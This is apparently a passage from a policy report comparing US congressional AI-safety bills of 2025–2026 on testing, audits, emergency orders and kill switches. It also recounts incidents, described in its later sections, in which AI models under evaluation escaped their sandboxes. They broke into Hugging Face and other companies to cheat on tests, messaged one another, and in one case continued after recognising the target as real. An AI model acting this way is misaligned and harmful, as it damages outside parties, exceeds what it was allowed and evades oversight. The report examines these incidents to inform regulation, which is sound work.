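These limits are a strong reason not to treat a passed test as proof of safety. A licence based on one set of results could reassure the public too much, and a developer might later cite the licence in court as evidence of care. But the limits are a poor argument against requiring tests, since testers have repeatedly found dangers and flaws that developers could then act on.

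These findings affect what a mandate should cover. If the duty to test began when a company started using a powerful model internally, it would cover models like the one Anthropic kept in-house in July. The company would also have to repeat the tests after major changes and let inspectors examine its monitoring, incident records and treatment of earlier warnings. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk. That supports adding continuous inspection to pre-release tests. Those tests would still be the last chance to examine an open-weight model before anyone could download it.

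A law would prevent a company from withdrawing inspectors' access and could let someone other than the company decide whether a redaction was justified. Inspectors now have neither protection. Resident teams of six at five developers would need 30 people. At $300,000 each, they would cost $9 million a year, more than half of CAISI's present funding but under a tenth of what the House draft would authorise.

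Inspectors who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see problems as the company does, and Boeing's history shows that formal authority doesn't prevent this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the government's assessments under the June order. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

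Inspectors also need standards to check models against. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" safety is premature because researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop standards by debating it. That is a reason for the law to limit redactions to real trade secrets and dangerous details, even though companies would resist it.

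Security would also have to improve, because a government inspectorate with access to every leading developer would be a far more attractive target than METR, which disclosed two security incidents in 2026. These included the theft of a key for using publicly available models, though METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

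## September 2025–September 2026: the bills and what each would require

Between September 2025 and September 2026, members of Congress put forward seven serious proposals on frontier AI. Only two would clearly require a company to let government testers examine a model before release, and neither would let officials block the model because of the results. Two other published bills would let officials shut a model down, but neither requires an outside test first.

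### Hawley and Blumenthal: testing by the Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a narrower bill on 29 September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of the training. Nobody could release such a model without meeting those duties, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

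The bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) contains no safety criteria, although the article reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met the bill's "required safety criteria". The department would test how likely a model was to escape control, deceive its operators or become a weapon for a foreign adversary, and then give the developer a report. A developer that had cooperated fully could then release the model immediately, even if the report found serious risks.

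The department could still hold a model back in practice. The bill sets no deadline for finishing the tests and does not define how much a developer must do to count as taking part, so an official with doubts could keep asking for more material. The harms to test for also include a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. No laboratory test measures those, and an official who wanted to delay a release could cite them.

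Because there are no agreed standards, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would collect evidence first. Its stated purpose is to give Congress "empirical data". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licences. If testing began on day 90, the recommendation would be based on about nine months of results. The department would also have to draw up options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

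Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was warning that regulation could hamper innovation and competition with China. That objection is stronger against this bill than it would be against a fixed wait, because the bill's testing period is open-ended. But the bill would probably cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which a rule that applied only to releases would miss. It counts a company as a developer once it takes steps to begin a training run, and the duty to take part does not depend on a planned release.

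### Warner: three weeks for the NSA

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) on 21 July 2026. Warner's office (2026) described it as creating a "mandatory secure testing environment" for the most advanced models before deployment. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. They would also have to enter the model in a public registry at NIST.

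The bill would make the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 mandatory and set a minimum period of access, where the order sets only a maximum. After testing, the NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. The bill would not require the developer to wait if the NSA had not finished after 21 days. King & Spalding also found no procedure for resolving disagreements over test results.

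Senator Mark Warner's bill has no compute threshold. According to the text from his office, it covers any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. That would include a small model that was unusually good at designing viruses. Developers would therefore have to test a model to find out whether it must undergo government testing. An Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would write and revise the evaluations used to determine whether a model is covered.

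The fine would be at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, or about $27 million a day, the minimum fine would be less than half a percent of revenue. The Attorney General would have to give notice and allow seven days to comply before enforcing the law. A company could perhaps release a model first, hand it over within a week of the notice and pay nothing. Testing would then come too late if the company had already published the weights.

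Developers have good reason to dislike handing over their weights, because every extra copy is another that spies could steal. The NSA would also receive powerful hacking tools from companies that could not refuse. Leading AI companies have instead proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. King & Spalding reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with the industry. Warner's bill would have the government do the testing but leave every decision about the results to the company.

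### Young and Cantwell: voluntary standards

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) on 26 February 2026, with Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat John Hickenlooper as co-sponsors. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law and have it promote voluntary standards and set up testbeds with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* from Young's office (2026). The first part of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) has "voluntary" in its heading and also covers evaluation tools.

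Industry likes this approach. In Senator Todd Young's office's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), the Software & Information Industry Association praises NIST's expertise in assessing national security risks and complains that the agency lacks resources. Supporters of a mandate can object that a developer could ignore all of it. Still, a later testing law would need a body able to run the tests, and this bill would strengthen CAISI's position.

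### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered frontier models as well as jobs, fraud, cybersecurity and research. Obernolte said they wanted comments to strengthen the draft before introducing it (Roll Call, 2026). On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a rewritten version of the draft's section on frontier models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, describes the bill as part of the same broader framework.

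Both texts would require large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and to publish their risk assessment results for each new model by the day of release. Neither requires anyone outside the company to test a model before release. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's requirements for safety plans closely track state law.

The draft went beyond state law mainly by requiring outside checks. Under the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), every developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a CAISI-licensed verifier to check twice a year whether it was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. Some in the industry objected to this "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

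In the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Obernolte and Trahan split this work in two and changed who has to do it:

| | Who qualifies, over the previous three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly audit of whether it followed its own plan |
| Very large developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus a licensed verifier that reports at least every six months on whether the plan is adequate |

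A company with steady revenue of $1.2 billion a year would have needed a licensed verifier under the draft but would not need one under the FRONTIER Act. However, a start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned only $60 million would now count as large, which makes sense because it could build a dangerous model long before it had many customers. The requirement to hire a verifier would begin only after the Commerce Department had licensed one that could take on clients, so delays at the department could postpone it indefinitely.

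Verifiers would judge a company's plan by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model expected to bring $50 billion in benefits would pass even if it had a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected harm would be $10 billion. Many people would not accept a 1 percent chance of a disaster that size, and estimates of both benefits and harm would be very rough. If a verifier found the safeguards inadequate, it would recommend changes, and the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The bill does not itself require the company to make the changes, though Commerce could write rules on when it must.

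Commerce's rules could also bring the bill closer to a testing mandate. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would set minimum requirements for companies' safety plans and might require particular tests before release. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient. The FRONTIER Act also leaves out the draft's whistleblower protections and its $100 million a year for CAISI.

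Under the bill, developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the draft. A loss of control would count as one even if nobody was hurt, which would close the gap in California's law that the Hugging Face hack exposed. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, interprets this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, but says the government could "still only act on large events".

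### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", a power that the June draft's section on frontier models did not contain. As in California and New York, the thresholds for a catastrophic risk are more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. A verifier that found an imminent risk of this kind would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

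The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days before completing a full finding. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding. Violating an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

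Developers would get some protection in return. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, state the conditions for lifting it and tell Congress within three days of issuing it. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the export-control letter to Anthropic, although Commerce could argue that such a letter rests on a different ground. But courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order was in place.

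This power is useful only if the Secretary learns of the danger in time. For a model from a smaller developer, the Secretary might first get detailed information from the company's report on release day. The Secretary could block that release after a tip-off or a voluntary CAISI test, but the bill would guarantee neither.

### Overriding state law

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would not have affected laws on what happens once a model is released. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and assessments, or incident reports. It is unclear whether the word "new" would exempt the duties that California and New York have already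 created.

The ban on outside assessments covers any state requirement to give someone access to a model for testing. The FRONTIER Act would therefore permanently block state testing mandates without creating a federal one. This gives supporters of mandatory testing a strong reason to oppose the bill as introduced.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. State officials could object, much as 40 attorneys general did to the 2025 moratorium, that Congress would be taking away their power to respond to new dangers. The draft's supporters replied that it would set one clear national standard while letting states protect children, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great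 American AI Act*, from Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Under both texts, state attorneys general could also receive companies' reports and sue for the federal penalties. This would give states a real share in enforcement, but only the federal government could change the rules.

### Lieu and Moran: a shutdown switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also introduced a bill on 23 July, days after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment. Lieu co-chairs the Democratic commission that had opposed the June draft, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bill would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office.

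The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary give such an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A dangerous test result would not qualify, because the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing.

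That exclusion makes sense, since companies would test less if every bad result could lead to a shutdown. But a lawyer could argue either way about whether it covers the hack that preceded the bill, which began while the OpenAI model was in a test but caused harm outside it. Lieu and Moran would do well to state that the exclusion doesn't cover escapes from a test.

The bill covers a company if it sells access to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and it earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A new model has earned nothing in the previous year, so a company might argue that the bill does not cover it yet. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could address this then.

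A company would have to be able to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut a model down. The fine for failing to do so would be up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an order. Switching off a model that hospitals or power companies rely on could be dangerous. The bill would require officials to consider that risk and milder steps, such as slowing the model or moving its work to an older version.

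In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), published by his office, Representative Ted Lieu defended the bill by pointing to closed-weight models that were already carrying out "unauthorized hacks of other companies". A shutdown switch suits those models but would not shut down downloaded copies of open-weight ones.

### The unpublished Senate draft

Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a Senate bill but had not published its text by the end of September. It would reportedly place a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court. It would also override some state laws. This approach differs greatly from Thune and Klobuchar's 2024 bill, which regulated AI by use.

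The bill's effect depends heavily on wording that the senators have not released. A developer could fairly object that it can't know in advance what a court will consider reasonable care. Supporters of testing could object that courts usually decide this after someone has been hurt. If the bill named specific tests as evidence of reasonable care, it would partly answer both objections.

### The proposals compared

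The table shows the proposals as they stood at the end of September 2026. "Not reported" means published accounts of the bill describe no such provision.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests or audits, and when | Can government stop a release? | Penalties | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, S. 2938 | Models above 10^26 operations | Energy Department, before release | Only if the company fails to cooperate | At least $1 million a day | No provision | Senate committee |
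| Young–Cantwell, S. 3952 | Volunteers | CAISI, by agreement | No | None for declining | Not reported | Senate committee |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Models above 10^26 operations; audits if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Licensed verifiers, twice a year | No | Up to $1 million a day per violation | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Never introduced as one bill |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for bigger developers | Auditors yearly; verifiers at least twice a year for the biggest | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Two House committees |
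| Lieu–Moran, H.R. 9917 | Systems costing over $100 million in computing, with at least $500 million in revenue | Nobody | No; shutdown only after an incident | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order | Overrides only public-records laws | Introduced in the House |
| Warner, S. 5061 | Models with dangerous capabilities | NSA, for at least 21 days before release | No | At least $100,000 a day | Not reported | Introduced in the Senate |
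| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Not public | Not public | Reportedly yes, subject to court challenge | Not public | Reportedly overrides some laws | Unpublished |

### One model under each bill

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June 2028, after whichever bill passed has taken full effect. Training the model took 3 × 10^26 operations and cost $400 million in computing, and the company will run it on its own servers. The company earned $4 billion from AI last year. Over the past three years, it earned $8 billion from AI and spent $15 billion on AI development. Its tests show that the model can help a moderately skilled hacker break into well-defended networks.

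Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the company would already be in the Energy Department's programme and would have handed over whatever the department requested. If the department confirmed the danger, it could recommend precautions but not order them. If the company had refused to share its training data and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $30 million in fines after 30 days of sales.

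Under Warner's bill, the company would have to register the model and give the NSA a working copy by 11 May. The NSA might advise the company to limit the model to vetted security firms for a few months, but the company could decline and release it to everyone on 1 June. Under the Young–Cantwell bill, the company could offer CAISI the model for testing or skip testing.

If the June draft had become law, the company would have to publish its risk assessments by 1 June. A licensed verifier would examine its safety practices twice a year, but not necessarily before this release. The draft might not treat the model's help to hackers as a catastrophic risk, because it counted cyberattacks only when a model acted without meaningful human oversight. In the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte and Trahan expanded the definition of catastrophic risk to include help with a "cyber weapon".

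The company would count as very large under the FRONTIER Act, so a licensed verifier would already be monitoring it. If the verifier concluded in late May that the model could soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, and Commerce served a provisional order on 25 May, the company would have until 4 June to ask for a hearing. If it asked on the last day, Commerce would have until 4 July to decide, and the provisional order would lapse by 9 July unless a final order replaced it. A final order issued on 5 July could keep the model off the market until 3 October. The company would have waited 41 days before a court could consider whether the evidence justified the restriction.

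Under the Lieu–Moran bill, Homeland Security could not act on the test results. The company could release the model once it had a working way to shut it down. If criminals used the model in August to cause $200 million in damage, that would probably count as a covered incident, since the company had not intended it. The Secretary could then order a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to a federal appeals court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

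Under the Senate draft, the company would have a strong reason to test carefully and keep records, because it might later have to prove it had taken reasonable care. If officials tried to block the release, the outcome would depend on which side had to go to court first. If their order took effect immediately, the company could lose much of its lead over its rivals during a two-month lawsuit, even if it won. If the government had to persuade a judge first, the company might release the model before the judge ruled.

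## July–October 2026: AI hacking incidents, calls for binding rules and the failure to legislate

Congress passed none of these bills in the summer and autumn of 2026, although AI models had broken into real companies' systems and OpenAI had asked for binding rules. In early September a bipartisan group of senators seemed close to introducing a bill. By the end of the month their talks had stalled, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump.

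### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they got around the barriers and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, played a smaller part.

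The intrusion began around 10 July and lasted several days. The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 28 July that the models had also got into four accounts on other online services. Hugging Face found no sign that the models had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

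Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its models until 20 July and announced their involvement the next day. By then the models had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May one of its teams noticed models reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another, neither of which should have been possible. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The company calculated that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

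The models were mostly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. Many models already had the answer they needed but kept going because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. This somewhat eases the concern that models have secret long-term plans, but safeguards remain a concern because the models attacked another company to get a better test score.

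OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused part of the training of its latest models. In late August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

### Anthropic's cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Staff began on 23 July and found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and that in six of them a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April.

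Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. At first, the models treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. The table lists these incidents alongside OpenAI's and a later one in a British government test.

| Target | Model | Known harm | Who discovered it | First made public |
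|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Intrusion into dozens of servers; limited private data taken | Hugging Face | 16 July |
| A company with the same name as the test's fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7 | Credentials taken; access to several hundred rows of live data | Anthropic | 30 July |
| A security company, hit by accident | Claude Mythos 5 | Malicious software ran on 15 systems; credentials taken | Anthropic | 30 July |
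| A third company | Anthropic research model | Break-in to one application | Anthropic | 30 July |
| People and organisations outside a British test | Claude Mythos 5 | Unauthorised actions on the live internet | UK AI Security Institute | 4 August |

Opus 4.7 identified the target as real in all four of its runs but continued anyway. The newest of the three models had already broken in when it reached the same conclusion, and it then stopped. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging but acknowledged that three unplanned cases are weak evidence of a trend.

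On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they had been willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view in public, but a company's first account of its own accident is a weak basis for policy. Outside investigators would have had less reason to start with the milder explanation.

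Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had not looked, or had kept quiet, the public would probably never have heard about them. No federal AI law required the company to look or to tell anyone.

The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced their bill on 23 July. On 10 August Democrat Greg Casar led 21 members in a letter asking Anthropic for more information, including the relevant logs, and calling for oversight hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails (Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026).

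### Warnings from inside the companies

The issue reached a much larger audience on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). News outlets called Coxon a whistleblower, though in Huamani's account he mainly criticised the companies' priorities and did not allege a particular hidden accident.

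Two of his former colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads related work at the company, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried. OpenAI's leaders had given similar warnings a few days earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

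Critics replied that the companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so the suspicion was reasonable. But it fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, as he told Axios. It does not fit his colleagues very well either, because the claims led David Sacks, who chairs the President's science and technology council, to demand that Anthropic pause its share offering until someone had investigated them (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*).

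Sincere forecasts can still be wrong. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and Axios conceded that outsiders cannot validate warnings this vague. The July incidents are better evidence for a testing law because investigators could establish what had happened.

The warnings also revived calls to stop development. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. In a letter to the companies, he quoted their earlier promises. Anthropic had pledged in 2023 to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures, and Meta and OpenAI had written in 2025 that they would halt development in some circumstances. A pause is a far stronger measure than a testing mandate, but opponents of regulation often responded to both proposals at once.

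### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and urged it to act before adjourning (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). OpenAI said the law should include common requirements for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of how far AI is speeding up its own development. It said companies should also have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model had broken into.

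This went well beyond what OpenAI had supported in 2024 and 2025, but Lehane did not ask for licensing or a federal power to block a model, and he did not endorse any of the bills before Congress. He also left open whether a developer could release a model that had done badly in the required tests. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists compulsory alignment checks before deployment among the demands, but Lehane's text describes that check as one OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model before wider use inside the company.

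In return, OpenAI wanted the rules to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, and not to become a way to restrict open-weight models. Lehane also wanted the federal government to set the standards for independent assessors. He did not make preemption of state laws a condition. OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted, and that day it endorsed four California bills, including one to create a system for approving outside assessors. Lehane called this "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common rules that Congress later adopts.

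Stanciuc cautions that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI already did much of what it proposed, so a law would have added only modest costs. OpenAI also had a more respectable reason to want one. It had slowed its own training after July "at significant cost", and a compulsory rule would impose similar costs on its rivals.

### What the other developers would accept

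Anthropic was willing to give the government more power than OpenAI had requested, since it already supported a law that would let officials block unsafe releases under fair procedures. On 31 August it also called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", meaning a way for companies to slow down together. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products may break antitrust law, so Anthropic needs the government's help to make a joint slowdown lawful, and it wants clear procedures in return.

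Google and Meta offered less, though both signed the voluntary accord on 29 September. Mark Zuckerberg told the White House meeting that companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. He said the public needed to be confident that the technology worked as intended. Accepting voluntary audits is much easier than supporting a law, and both companies had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Meta had also made suspending state AI laws a top priority in 2025, so it would probably want relief from those laws most in exchange for a federal mandate. Google seems to have wanted faster building permits that month. Trump wrote that the company was planning a huge plant in Finland because permits were too hard to get in the United States.

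Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia also joined the accord. Musk had spoken to Trump in May, shortly before Trump dropped the first draft of his order on voluntary testing, which may suggest that Musk had little enthusiasm for compulsory testing.

### The coalition letter

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September to ask for binding rules. The signatories of the letter, published by ARI (2026), included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

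They made three main demands. The government, "not AI companies", should set enforceable safety standards. Independent evaluators should examine advanced models before companies deploy them to the public or to their own staff. Federal law should set minimum requirements that states are free to exceed.

Despite their difference in tone, the coalition and OpenAI both wanted compulsory rules, independent assessment and room for states to act while Congress did not. They differed mainly over trust. The coalition wrote that companies had "broken the public trust time and again" and feared that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, which signed the letter, had already responded to Coxon's resignation by arguing that calls for voluntary slowdowns were not enough.

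The letter leaves Congress to decide which agency should run the tests and which results should stop a release. The signatories' demand for enforceable standards implies some kind of pass mark, but evaluators do not yet know how to set one for many dangers.

### From momentum to stalemate

The most promising effort was a bill that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. Few AI proposals had ever had more powerful sponsors, since Thune led the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill.

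Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, had already raised concerns on X on 9 September. Two days later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go but still considered it the most likely route to action that year.

Reports on 14 and 15 September described parts of the draft. Stan reported that it would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Senators were still debating whether it should also let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Under such a system, developers would test their own models and an official would review the evidence.

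Cantwell wanted more than that, telling the Senate on 15 September that the country needed strong federal standards with "independent testing and real safeguards". She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She was not then part of the negotiations, but as the committee's senior Democrat she could make it much harder for Klobuchar to win other Democrats' support.

Supporters of testing also disagreed about which agency should run it. Josh Hawley wanted the Energy Department to run the programme, and Mark Warner had chosen the NSA. Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, defended placing it in the Commerce Department, in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Her objection applied to both Warner's bill and the White House's secret framework.

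On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that fears of AI taking over the world were a "HOAX", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. In another post that day, he said the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported the posts.

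June's export controls on Anthropic had shown that Trump was partly right about existing powers, but none of those powers required testing. He also wrote that China would do nothing to hinder AI, although China already requires a security assessment before companies launch most chatbots.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on 15 September that AI companies could regulate themselves. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, adding that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. He rejected a moratorium, saying it would make America lose its edge over China.

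The best evidence for Johnson's view is that OpenAI had just paused training at its own expense, and Anthropic had stopped some tests and training for weeks, without any law requiring it. But both acted only after their models had broken into other people's systems. Self-restraint also becomes harder as competition increases. Companies that would all prefer to slow down together may keep going because any company that slows alone loses ground, which is why Anthropic wanted coordination. Johnson's objection to a moratorium also does not apply to a testing mandate, which would not stop development.

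Other Republicans fell between these positions. Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax, but wanted industry to write its own rules first and Congress to put some of them into law later. Hawley thought the administration was right to test models informally and wanted a law to make sure the testing continued. He and his co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

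Thune said on 15 September that he was still working with Klobuchar but was unsure whether their bill would gain support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote in the time available. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day.

### Requests for unanimous consent

Some senators tried to avoid the usual process by seeking unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask on 16 September for passage of a bill requiring an AI "kill switch". Developers would decide whether to shut down their own models, which avoided one major dispute but meant the bill would not have helped if a developer refused. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*) that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably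 afterwards too.

Warner also sought unanimous consent for an AI proposal, but Cruz blocked it by objecting, and the Senate passed nothing. Cruz had called the danger "scary as hell", but he was pursuing his own bill through the Commerce Committee and said publicly that a markup there depended on bipartisan agreement. Passing Warner's proposal by unanimous consent would have bypassed both the committee and the bargain Cruz was trying to reach over state law.

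On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that the talks had stalled. Their committee would not act before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said any markup would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January, and added, "I'm frustrated by that." In October Cantwell put forward her own proposal for a federal role in testing.

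### The White House accord

Later on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" was the name Trump now preferred for AI. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), the executives at the meeting included Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang.

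The companies promised four layers of oversight:

| Layer | Who does the checking |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that build and run the models |
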